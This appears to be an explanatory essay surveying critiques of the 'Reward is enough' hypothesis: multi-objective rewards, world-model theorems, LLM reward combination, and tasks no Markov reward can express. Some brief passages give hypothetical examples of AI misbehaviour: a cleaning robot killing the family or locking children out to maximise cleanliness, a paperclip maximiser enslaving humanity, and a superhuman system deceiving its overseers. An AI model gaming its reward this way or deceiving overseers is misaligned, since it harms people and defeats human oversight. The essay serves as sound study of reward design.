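Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, disputes the second step of the argument, in which Silver and colleagues write that behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must" yield the whole list of abilities. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers "No, it must not", because a robot could also keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer can forbid this, but then a human has supplied much of the intelligence and has to supply more whenever the household changes, such as when a toddler or a parakeet joins it.

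The example is slightly less damaging than it looks, because the robot's reward comes from a person's inspections and killing the inspectors could end the reward. But less drastic shortcuts would still work, such as locking the children out of the kitchen, which takes less social intelligence than persuading them to be tidy. So even where the best behaviour is clever, it need not involve the abilities Silver and colleagues had in mind, and nobody can tell which abilities it involves without knowing what else the robot can do.

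A general proof would be better than examples, and for one important ability there is something close to one. That ability is modelling the world. Sutton told Hanson that specifying the reward was enough to drive the creation of a model, since "You need a model in order to get a reward." Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their agents receive goals such as "reach this state, then that one", and their theorem applies to any agent that does reasonably well on goals with many stages. From such an agent's choices alone, one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate P̂ satisfies

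|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of stages the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices narrow down the odds. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 stages, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. With 201 stages, it is within 0.05. Even with δ = 0.5, 51 stages give an estimate within about 0.14. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

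This supports Sutton, but Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals one step away without having learned such a model. And their theorem is about an agent that can pursue many different goals, whereas the squirrel and the pebble collector each have one reward.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, if we start out knowing nothing about an environment with N states and m actions, learning the optimal policy for a single reward gives us exactly N log₂ m bits of information about it. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in all states. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing the environment completely takes 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities, so knowing the best policy for one reward leaves most of the environment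 unknown.

The 46 bits are just the length of the policy written as a list of 20 choices among 5 actions. As Silver and colleagues expect, the number does not depend on which reward the agent maximises, but it also doesn't grow when the reward is harder to get. Harwood and colleagues average over all possible environments, most of which have no useful structure, and both theorems assume that the agent can see the complete state of the world. A real forest has useful structure, and an agent in it can see only part of the state.

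So Silver and colleagues need a further premise to get from one reward to a rich model. They supply it in their discussion of general intelligence, where they argue that a long life in a complex world involves so many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, that an animal can maximise its one reward only by being good at all of them. This clearly isn't true of the can-collecting robot, but if it is true of the squirrel, then the squirrel is close to the kind of agent that Richens and colleagues describe.

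### Would a learner find them?

A learner may be unable to learn an ability that the highest reward requires. For example, a high score in Montezuma's Revenge requires collecting keys, but a beginner that acts at random hardly ever gets a reward. Silver and colleagues write that if an agent can keep improving its reward, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. But an agent may not be able to keep improving. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird got stuck when eating worms was its only reward.

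Singh also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and a footnote in it allows the agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal. This distinction is sensible, but it changes what "reward is enough" means. The pebble story suggests that almost any simple reward will do, but the bird's best reward was found by searching through many candidates.

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar, however much it would gain. Even Skinner's experiments depended on a lucky choice of action, since pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box without any reward. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a network that takes in a board position and outputs move probabilities, and a method for searching through future moves, so it did not have to discover that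 it was playing a game or that players take turns.

The claim that "reward cannot create" is too strong, because trial and error also produces new combinations. AlphaZero found new openings that nobody had programmed into it. Roitblat's comparison with evolution shows that selection can produce a bat, given enough variation and perhaps millions of years. So the objection is about how long learning takes, and Silver and colleagues decline to give a guarantee about that. AlphaZero also got rewards unusually easily. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins nearly every game, so it never has to wait long to find out what works.

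*Reward Is Not Enough*, a blog post from soon after the paper, gives an example of how a single reward can fail during learning. If a young bird gets more reward the better it sings, it will find practice least rewarding when it sings badly, which is when it most needs to practise. If it gets more reward for singing worse, it will practise but not improve. According to the post, evolution solved this with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for better singing, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the singing is bad.

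Another of the post's examples is a camper who wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. If every part of his brain learned to make such bad moments less likely, he might sensibly stop camping in the outback. But he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. Perception therefore needs to learn from what is there, whether or not it is pleasant.

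Silver and colleagues answer both the bird and the camper examples by saying that an effective agent can use additional signals, including predictions of what it will observe, as long as these help it get more reward in the end. The post anticipates this answer and accepts it, but says the paper seemed to mean something else. The post shows that sending one reward to every part of a brain is a bad way to learn, which is compatible with using one reward to judge the whole animal. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) similarly argues that training only on an external reward fails to produce internal representations that generalise to open-ended problems.

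Silver and colleagues also allow the agent to start with some knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines. Their example is a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They add that such knowledge is limited, because an agent has a finite capacity and useful knowledge is hard to build in. But if a robot starts with most of the knowledge it needs, we can learn little about reward from its success. Glukhov thinks real robots will always need a lot of built-in knowledge, because nobody can let a kitchen robot learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

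Glukhov is less convincing about invention. Glukhov argues that no agent trained on a single reward could rediscover certain human creations, such as block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair errors. New results soon undermined this argument. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists reinforcement-learning systems from 2022 and 2023 that replaced sorting and matrix-multiplication algorithms that computer scientists had not improved in 50 years.

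### Is the hypothesis empty?

Roitblat also accuses the paper of circularity, because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence as maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge is fair against Sutton's remark that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition". It is less fair against the claims about particular abilities, because the definition of reward doesn't imply, for example, that a pebble collector would need to understand tides.

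A related worry is that one can always find a reward to fit any behaviour. If an agent gets 1 whenever it does what the behaviour prescribes and 0 otherwise, that behaviour is optimal. A robot that spins on the spot all day, for example, maximises a reward for spinning. Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner on this point. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to suppose that past reward had linked that word to some feature of the painting. If the person had said "hideous", he would have had to suppose the same about some other feature.

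Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that any behaviour can in principle be encoded by a reward chosen to induce it, but say their claim is much stronger. It requires a reward that nobody designed to produce the ability, such as food or cleanliness, and an ability that arises because it helps the agent obtain that reward. This excludes the reward for spinning and a reward for labelling objects correctly.

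The hypothesis works better for machines than for animals, because we know what a machine's reward is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that nobody can work out a person's reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. Likewise, a squirrel that stops collecting nuts may no longer want them, or may want them and be bad at getting them.

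Glukhov's examples from economics run into this problem. If the reward is money, innovators and career criminals are bad at maximising it, since on average innovators gain little and most criminals would earn more in other work. A defender can reply that innovators also want fulfilment, but Glukhov answers that once we add enough such rewards, we can't say what anybody is maximising. As an account of human behaviour, the hypothesis is testable but often false if we fix the reward in advance, and no evidence can count against it if we don't. Glukhov also doubts that the different costs and benefits share a common unit. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that reward should not be a single number.

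The stronger claim probably can't be tested as worded, with "can be understood as", because almost anything can be understood in almost any way. But Silver and colleagues also make a testable prediction, that many different rewards will lead to similar abilities if the world is rich enough. A researcher could train several agents of the same kind in a rich simulated world, rewarding one for pebbles, another for food and a third for cleanliness, then check each for memory, planning and communication, and repeat the experiment in a simpler world. If the prediction is right, the agents' abilities should overlap in the rich world and be more limited in the simple one.

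If the agents earned nearly the maximum reward in the rich world without these abilities, the second step of the argument would be false there. If they never earned much reward, the result would count against the conjecture, although a defender could blame the algorithm. Small experiments suggest that the choice of reward matters a great deal. In Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, even the size of the penalty for thirst made a large difference. But that grid had only 36 squares, and a defender would call it far too simple.

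This reply is reasonable, but researchers need a way to measure an environment's richness before they run an experiment. Otherwise, a defender can always say afterwards that the environment was too poor. Lecture slides from McGill University, *Reward is Enough*, call the paper a thought experiment and describe most environments in reinforcement-learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough", but name the natural world as one that is. Researchers also need a way to measure the abilities themselves. Abel and colleagues want future work to assess whether reward produces the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour, because an agent could find its way around a kitchen by planning or by following a long list of memorised responses.

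## 2021 to 2022: the case for several rewards instead of one

Vamplew and colleagues answered "Reward is enough" in the same year. They don't object to reward maximisation itself, but they think the reward should be a *vector*, a list with one number for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, would get separate rewards for travel time, safety and fuel use.

Silver and colleagues do hold the view that the critics attack. Their hypothesis doesn't itself specify that reward is a single number, but they define reward as a scalar and treat problems with several objectives as special cases that a scalar can handle through "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall giving a talk on the subject in 2015, after which Sutton said there was "no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

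### Two extremes and a compromise

Suppose a kitchen robot has two objectives, cleaning and cooking. It can clean all day, cook all day, or do some of each and lose time switching between them. The (cleaning, cooking) values of these policies are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto front*. All three of the robot's policies are on it, because switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other.

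The usual way to choose is a weighted sum. Give cleaning a weight w between 0 and 1, and cooking the rest:

score = w × cleaning + (1 − w) × cooking

If cleaning has weight w and cooking has weight 1 − w, cleaning all day scores 10w, cooking all day scores 10(1 − w), and the mixed day always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the extremes always scores 5 or more, and the mixed day never scores highest. If the mixed day were worth (6, 6), it would score highest under equal weights. On a graph of the two objectives, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the extremes, in what Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region of the front.

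A household could easily prefer the mixed day. If it has no use for a clean kitchen without dinner, or for dinner in a dirty kitchen, its utility might be the lower of the two numbers, and the three policies would then score 0, 0 and 4.

It is also hard to control an agent's behavior by adjusting weights. Changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches this robot from cooking all day to cleaning all day. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn that doubling the reward for power output will not generally double the output. They describe two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. A single hand-built reward gave acceptable results in the first study, and comparing several utility functions led to better policies in the second.

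Silver and colleagues also say that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities, which need not be weighted sums. If the robot's reward is the lower of its two totals at the end of the day, the reward is a single number and the mixed day is the best policy. Vamplew and colleagues object that a reward which arrives only at the end makes learning slow. Bowling and colleagues' method partly avoids this by rewarding each rise in utility as it happens. A robot with 3 units of cleaning and 2 of cooking would get a reward of 1 for the next unit of cooking and nothing for the next unit of cleaning. The robot has to keep track of both totals, so it is reasonable to ask why it should not learn from them directly. That question is about efficient learning, though, and the single number still represents what the household wants.

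Preferences with a *lexicographic* ordering are harder to express as a single number. An agent with such preferences might compare options on safety first and consider speed only to break ties. If safety varies continuously, no utility function reproduces this order. Each level of safety would need its own interval on the number line to hold the different speeds, and the line cannot contain that many separate intervals. If injuries are counted in whole numbers and deliveries never take more than 100 minutes, a penalty of 101 per injury and 1 per minute puts injuries first. Even then, the agent would accept a 1% risk of an injury to save two minutes, which someone who puts safety first would refuse.

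### Every day, or on average

Now let the robot toss a coin each morning to decide whether to clean or cook all day. On average it achieves (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. But on any particular day it achieves (10, 0) or (0, 10), so one objective always gets nothing. Whether the coin toss is a good policy depends on when the household applies its utility function u to the day's return G:

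utility of the expected return: u(E[G]) = min(5, 5) = 5

expected utility of the return: E[u(G)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

The mixed day is worth 4 under both measures. A family that wants dinner every evening should use the second measure and choose the mixed day. A company that runs a thousand such robots and pools their work should use the first and choose the coin toss. The two measures always agree when the utility is a weighted sum, so the choice between them matters only for non-linear utilities.

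Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days can make up for late ones and only the average journey matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately. A patient choosing a treatment also cares about the single outcome rather than the average, and would probably object to a doctor who chose by tossing a coin. Judging a policy by its average can give a very different result from judging it by each episode. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy averages 1.5 a step on both objectives and another averages 1, yet the first has a utility of zero in every episode.

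Random policies also weaken the argument about concave regions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may be random, weighted sums can find everything on the Pareto front of average returns. In the kitchen, the coin toss dominates the mixed day on average, so (4, 4) is no longer on that front. With equal weights, the coin toss, cleaning every day and cooking every day all get the highest available score of 5, so a learner with this reward may settle on either cleaning or cooking every day. No other scalar reward can make the coin toss score higher than both, because its expected reward is always halfway between the rewards for its two outcomes.

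One way round this is to give the robot a longer memory. If an episode lasts 30 days, the robot can clean and cook on alternate days and finish with (150, 150). Alternating is its best policy if the reward at the end of the month equals the lower of the two totals. This fails only when the average is over separate runs that no single agent can observe, such as a thousand robots that each work for one day. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines more generally which multi-objective tasks a Markov reward can express.

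Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that one problem may need several of these measures at once. A worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by one large dose, a high monthly total, or a high average over years. Limiting one does not guarantee a safe level of the others.

### A reward that keeps changing

Another reply is to let the reward change during learning. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea. An MDP, or *Markov decision process*, is the standard formal model of an agent's states, actions and rewards. Four DeepMind researchers wrote the paper, and one of them, Singh, also co-wrote "Reward is enough".

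Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that an agent spends taking action a in state s. For an ordinary reward r, the agent's average reward is

Σ r(s, a) × d(s, a)

This is a weighted sum of the shares, with the rewards as weights. In a convex MDP, the agent instead tries to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function f(d). Examples of such goals include visiting all states as evenly as possible, copying how an expert divides its time, and keeping some quantity under a limit.

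Zahavy and colleagues show that some of these goals can't be captured by any fixed reward. Every fixed reward has at least one best policy that never chooses at random. But an agent with no memory has to choose at random to go left and right equally often from the same spot. If the reward favours left, the best policy is always to go left, and if it favours neither direction, always going left earns as much as tossing a fair coin.

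They turn the problem into a game between two players. One is an ordinary reinforcement learner. The other sets the reward for each round based on the learner's average behavior so far. Suppose the company with a thousand robots wants to raise the lower of its two averages. In round one the second player rewards cleaning, so the learner cleans all day. Cooking now has the lower average, so in round two the second player rewards cooking. The average of the two policies is (5, 5). With suitable algorithms for both players, the average of the policies after K rounds approaches the best possible result, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

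*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds a good compromise by searching for weights. In the kitchen example, the best score for a given weight w is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). This is lowest at w = ½, where it is 5, the same score the coin toss achieves on its worse objective.

So a learner that only maximises a scalar can achieve goals that no fixed scalar reward expresses. But f defines the goal, and somebody outside the learner has to store f and keep rewriting the reward. The result is also an average over many policies, none of which has to be good on its own, so it doesn't help the family that wants dinner every evening. If f is not convex, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best possible result.

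### When priorities change

Sutton's remark may mean that an agent needs a single ranking of its options because it can do only one thing at a time. Vamplew and colleagues accept this, and their agent has a utility function that turns the vector of rewards into one number. The agent does this itself after receiving the separate rewards, whereas a designer who combines them beforehand discards the separate numbers.

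The lost information matters when someone's priorities change. Suppose a robot trained with a weight of 0.7 on cleaning has stored only the scores of its three policies, which are 7, 3 and 4. If the household lowers the weight to 0.3, the robot can't calculate the new scores from the old ones, since a 7 could have come from (10, 0) or from (7, 7). A robot that stored the vectors can calculate them without retraining and start cooking. If the household then decides to prioritize the worse-off objective, the same robot can switch to the mixed day, provided it kept that policy. An algorithm that stores only the best policy for each set of weights would have discarded it.

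Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car when the price of fuel rises sharply. A car trained on a scalar reward needs a new reward and more training, while one trained on several rewards can switch to a policy it has already learned for a driver who cares more about fuel. Switching works only for objectives that were included in training. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city that trains a traffic system to limit total pollution, then finds that pollution is high around a school and has to add a new objective and train again.

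Separate values also make decisions easier to explain. If a robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve, an agent with a scalar value function can report only that swerving was worth, say, 3.451 less. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner might then decide that the robot overestimated the risk or gave too much weight to bumping into the dog.

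These advantages are real, but they come from keeping separate records, which an agent with a scalar reward can also do. Silver and colleagues allow their agent to learn from additional signals, so it could predict how much fuel each policy uses even if its reward is a single number, though somebody would have to design it to do so. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that learning from vectors generally takes more computation, and that the extra computation grows with the number of objectives.

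### The evidence from biology

Vamplew and colleagues argue that evolution produced vector rewards, as we would expect if they are better than scalar ones. An animal seeks food, water, sex and company, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. The researchers find multiple objectives at five levels, from brain chemistry up to human values such as security and fairness. Even salt has several signals, which come from taste receptors, the gut, and detectors of how concentrated the blood is.

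They also argue that pain and hunger could not share one reward signal, because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days. This doesn't follow, because a single number can fall sharply when an animal is hurt and slowly as it gets hungry.

Part of the brain just behind the forehead seems to represent the value of different things in a "common currency". Vamplew and colleagues reply that the relative values change with hunger and thirst. But the reward for food changes in the same way in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which still combines the body's needs into one number. The evidence shows that many things influence an animal's choices, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show whether the brain combines them into one number before the animal acts.

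Their evidence about learning is better. They cite a model by Byrnes in which the brain chemical dopamine carries three kinds of teaching signal: one about how well life is going overall, one about particular movements, and one that corrects specific errors. If that is right, different parts of the brain learn from different signals, as in the example of the young bird learning to sing.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a scalar reward might develop separate internal rewards, since evolution produced animals with many objectives from a single criterion. They think it is more practical for designers to provide these rewards, but admit that this is not an argument against the hypothesis. They also accept that a scalar reward could produce some of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, such as learning and imitation. They doubt that it could produce the full complexity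 of human language, in which a speaker may want both to persuade someone and to keep their trust. But an agent with only one objective still has a reason to protect trust if it plans far enough ahead, because it will need to persuade the same person again.

### Is a single reward more dangerous?

In the preprint, Vamplew and colleagues call scalar rewards "undesirable" as a basis for artificial general intelligence because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They go further in the 2022 journal version, calling them "insufficient" for building one aligned with human interests. Silver and colleagues had presented their pebble collector as a success, but Vamplew and colleagues liken it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses all available resources to make paperclips. They want such an agent to have further objectives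 for safety, law and ethics.

A designer could also subtract a penalty for harm from a scalar reward. Listing objectives separately makes it easier to see what is missing, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe, which also depends heavily on the utility function. Mertens and colleagues simulated a month's rota for three workers and three toxic tasks, with a separate reward for each worker's exposure. When they maximised the utility of average exposure, the policy protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third. This happened even more often when they combined daily, monthly and long-term limits. Their utility function was S-shaped, so once a worker was far over the limit, further exposure reduced utility by almost nothing. A utility equal to that of the worst-off worker would have discouraged sacrificing one worker.

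Vamplew and colleagues are more convincing about correcting mistakes. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies for different priorities, an overseer selects one, and people later review the results and adjust the priorities or add objectives. An agent that is unsure which trade-off people want could also ask. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system that has never weighed an animal's safety against production could call someone or shut down. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand, and that using several objectives would not guarantee control over it.

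### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models now routinely face this problem because they want answers that are correct, short, safe and well formatted. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), multi-objective methods generally combine the separate rewards in a carefully balanced weighted sum. Kimi k1.5, for instance, was trained with a length reward that had its own weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that even methods that borrow from multi-objective reinforcement learning learn from a single combination of rewards.

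Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that adding rewards together loses information in GRPO, a common training method. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a question, and each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. The scores are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so passing both tests counts no more than passing one. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, scores each reward separately and then adds the scores, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2.

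They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Length was the easier reward, and models tended to maximise it first at the expense of accuracy. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. It worked better to give the length reward only for correct answers. These are the results on AIME, a set of competition problems:

| Training | Correct | Too long |
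|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

A reward for length that depends on correctness is a non-linear utility, like that of the household that doesn't value a clean kitchen without dinner. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes similar rules. A response that fails any essential criterion gets zero for the whole checklist. If a response's checklist score is below a half, that score caps its reward for general quality. In both cases the developers put the non-linear rule into a scalar reward, as Silver and colleagues would expect.

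Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the weights during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, they argue that fixed weights miss the concave regions of the Pareto front. This matters less for language models, which can mix strategies because they choose their words partly at random, although a real network may not be able to represent every useful mixture. Their better argument is that a model masters some objectives early, and fixed weights keep training it on them. One of their methods raises the whole reward whenever the model reaches a new point on the front. Compared with fixed weights alone, this method improved average accuracy, length and clarity together in four of nine comparisons, and made at least one of them worse in the other five.

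A few researchers wait longer before combining the vector of rewards into one number. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) trains the model with a separate value estimate for each objective. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) turns a checklist into a single number but tries to lose less information than averaging does. Two responses that pass different items can get the same weighted average, so the method instead rewards the estimated quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures. On one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, training on this estimate scored 1.7 points higher than training on the weighted average.

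## 2021 to 2024: tasks that no Markov reward can express

In 2021 Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward is one that ignores earlier history. Developers who combine several rewards into one number assume that some number captures what they want, which is false for these tasks if the reward is Markov. Two of the colleagues, Precup and Singh, also co-wrote "Reward is enough", and a third, Littman, helped to formulate the reward hypothesis.

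### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind for Bob, but she can't explain it to him. She can only attach a reward to each state and action, and Bob then maximises the discounted sum. If we define a task as a reward to maximise, the reward hypothesis becomes trivially true, so Alice needs a way of describing tasks that doesn't mention reward. Abel and colleagues consider three:

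- A *set of acceptable policies*. Alice lists the policies she would be happy with, and rejects all others.
- An *ordering of policies*. Alice ranks policies from great to terrible, and may leave some unranked.
- An *ordering of trajectories*. Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She might prefer the ones that reach a goal safely within thirty steps.

Naming only the best policy would be simpler, but it leaves out how the other policies compare. If Alice tells Bob only the fastest route across a room with a fire in it, he can't tell whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

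A reward *realises* a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward realises an ordering if the values or returns follow that order. The policies are all deterministic, with one fixed action for each state.

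### Vacuum once, mop once

Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and an office. In each room it vacuums or mops, and either way it then moves to the other room. Its owner wants both jobs done on every round and doesn't mind which room gets which. The acceptable policies, listing the kitchen's action first, are (vacuum, mop) and (mop, vacuum). This is an *exclusive or*, because the robot has to take each action in exactly one room.

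Let k be the total discounted reward that a policy collects in the kitchen and o the total it collects in the office, with a subscript for the job it does there. The robot's movements don't depend on its actions, so the value of a policy is just the sum of the two:

V(vacuum, mop) = k_v + o_m
V(mop, vacuum) = k_m + o_v
V(vacuum, vacuum) = k_v + o_v
V(mop, mop) = k_m + o_m

The first two values have the same total as the last two. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V\*, that total is 2V\*. Neither of the other policies can be worth more than V\*, so each must be worth exactly V\*. A robot that vacuums both rooms and never mops is therefore optimal too. The looser version also fails, because if the other two policies were both worse, their total would be lower. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor, or the way actions move the robot between rooms, doesn't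 help.

A reward can express some other tasks only under the looser version. If the owner objects only to mopping twice, a reward of 1 for vacuuming puts all three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, but no reward can make those three equal without making the fourth equal to them too.

The "always go in the same direction" task from the lecture slides has a similar problem. Abel and colleagues use a version in which a robot has to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both policies pass through every cell of the loop. If both are optimal, then moving clockwise and moving anticlockwise are both optimal in every cell. Any mixture of optimal moves is optimal, so a robot that shuffles between two neighbouring cells would earn as much as one that completes the circuit. A clockwise move is right only if the robot was already going clockwise, which can't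 be determined from its position alone.

Another of their counterexamples is less interesting because it requires a reward that separates two policies which differ only in a state the robot never reaches. The policies lead to the same behaviour, so they earn the same reward, and it is hard to see why Alice should care about the difference.

### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's value is

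V = Σ ρ(s, a) × R(s, a)

If Alice knows the environment, she can calculate every ρ, so only the rewards R are unknown. Her requirements are that the acceptable policies have equal values and that

V(acceptable) ≥ V(unacceptable) + ε

for some positive margin ε. These are linear constraints, and a standard method called linear programming can find rewards that satisfy them or show that none do. For the cleaning robot, they require V\* to be at least V(vacuum, vacuum) + ε and at least V(mop, mop) + ε. Adding these gives 2V\* ≥ 2V\* + 2ε, so ε can't be positive.

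The number of policies could make this impractical. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. The algorithm therefore compares the acceptable policies only with their *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this environment, only 30 policies differ from a given policy in a single state.

This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. An optimal policy has to be acceptable, so if the starting policy is unacceptable, the sequence must include a policy on the fringe. The starting policy is then worth no more than that fringe policy, which is worth less than any acceptable one.

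By the same reasoning, a Markov reward can express a task only if any two acceptable policies are connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in one state. The cleaning robot's two acceptable policies differ in both rooms, and neither policy between them is acceptable, so no Markov reward can express the task.

The algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, though an ordering of policies might itself list a million policies. It also works only if rewards can take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward can express an ordering of policies is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a task. Each statement and its negation become two outcomes, the ordering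 forces exactly one of them to have a reward of 1, and finding the rewards solves the puzzle.

Alice may also need to know which environment Bob will be in. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and two buttons. In the first environment, button 1 keeps Bob where he is and button 2 sends him to the other room. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Alice wants Bob to press 1 in room A and 2 in room B. In the first environment, this takes him to A and keeps him there, so A must have the higher reward. In the second, it takes him to B and keeps him there, so B must have the higher reward. Alice can choose suitable room rewards for each environment separately, but no single choice works for both.

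This example depends on giving rewards for rooms alone. A reward of 1 for pressing the right button would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures occur when rewards depend on actions, but they do not prove it.

### How common are such tasks?

To find out how often Markov rewards fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran their algorithm on each set. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. More sets were expressible under the looser requirement, and fewer were when the acceptable policies were more numerous or less alike.

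They take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. But random sets of policies are a poor sample of the tasks that people want done. An environment of this size has 3⁴ = 81 policies, each with 8 neighbours. If all the states matter, a random pair has an 8 in 80 chance of being neighbours, so 90% of pairs fail the chain test. Real tasks have more structure, which could make them easier or harder to express.

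In their second experiment, a robot crossed a 4 × 3 grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. The floor was slippery, so 35% of the time the robot moved at right angles to the direction it chose. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, when the robot was next to the fire, it chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. The robot learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. With the reward that the researchers' algorithm had designed, it quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but never matched either policy.

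This shows that a learner can use the designed reward, at least in a tiny world. It doesn't show that the usual reward is worse, because the two rewards favour slightly different policies. The designed reward also had an advantage, since the researchers had calculated it from the policies the learner was meant to find.

### Several objectives, risk, and what could have happened

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate look for general conditions that determine which tasks a Markov reward can express. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, including ones that choose actions at random. They note that some reward can always make a given deterministic policy optimal. But a learner rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

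They begin with tasks that have several objectives. A single Markov reward can express such a task only if the ordering is the one given by some weighted sum of the separate rewards. For example, Alice might want a delivery robot to reach a safety score of 5 and, once it has, to be as fast as possible. These are four policies with their (safety, speed) scores:

- (4, 0) is better than (3, 9), because both are below 5 and only safety counts.
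- (6, 9) is better than (7, 0), because both are above 5 and only speed counts.

Both comparisons set one point of safety against nine points of speed. A weighted sum would have to favour safety in both or speed in both, so no weights give Alice's ordering. Except in trivial cases, no weights can reproduce a ranking of policies by the objective they do worst on, or one that compares objectives in strict order of priority.

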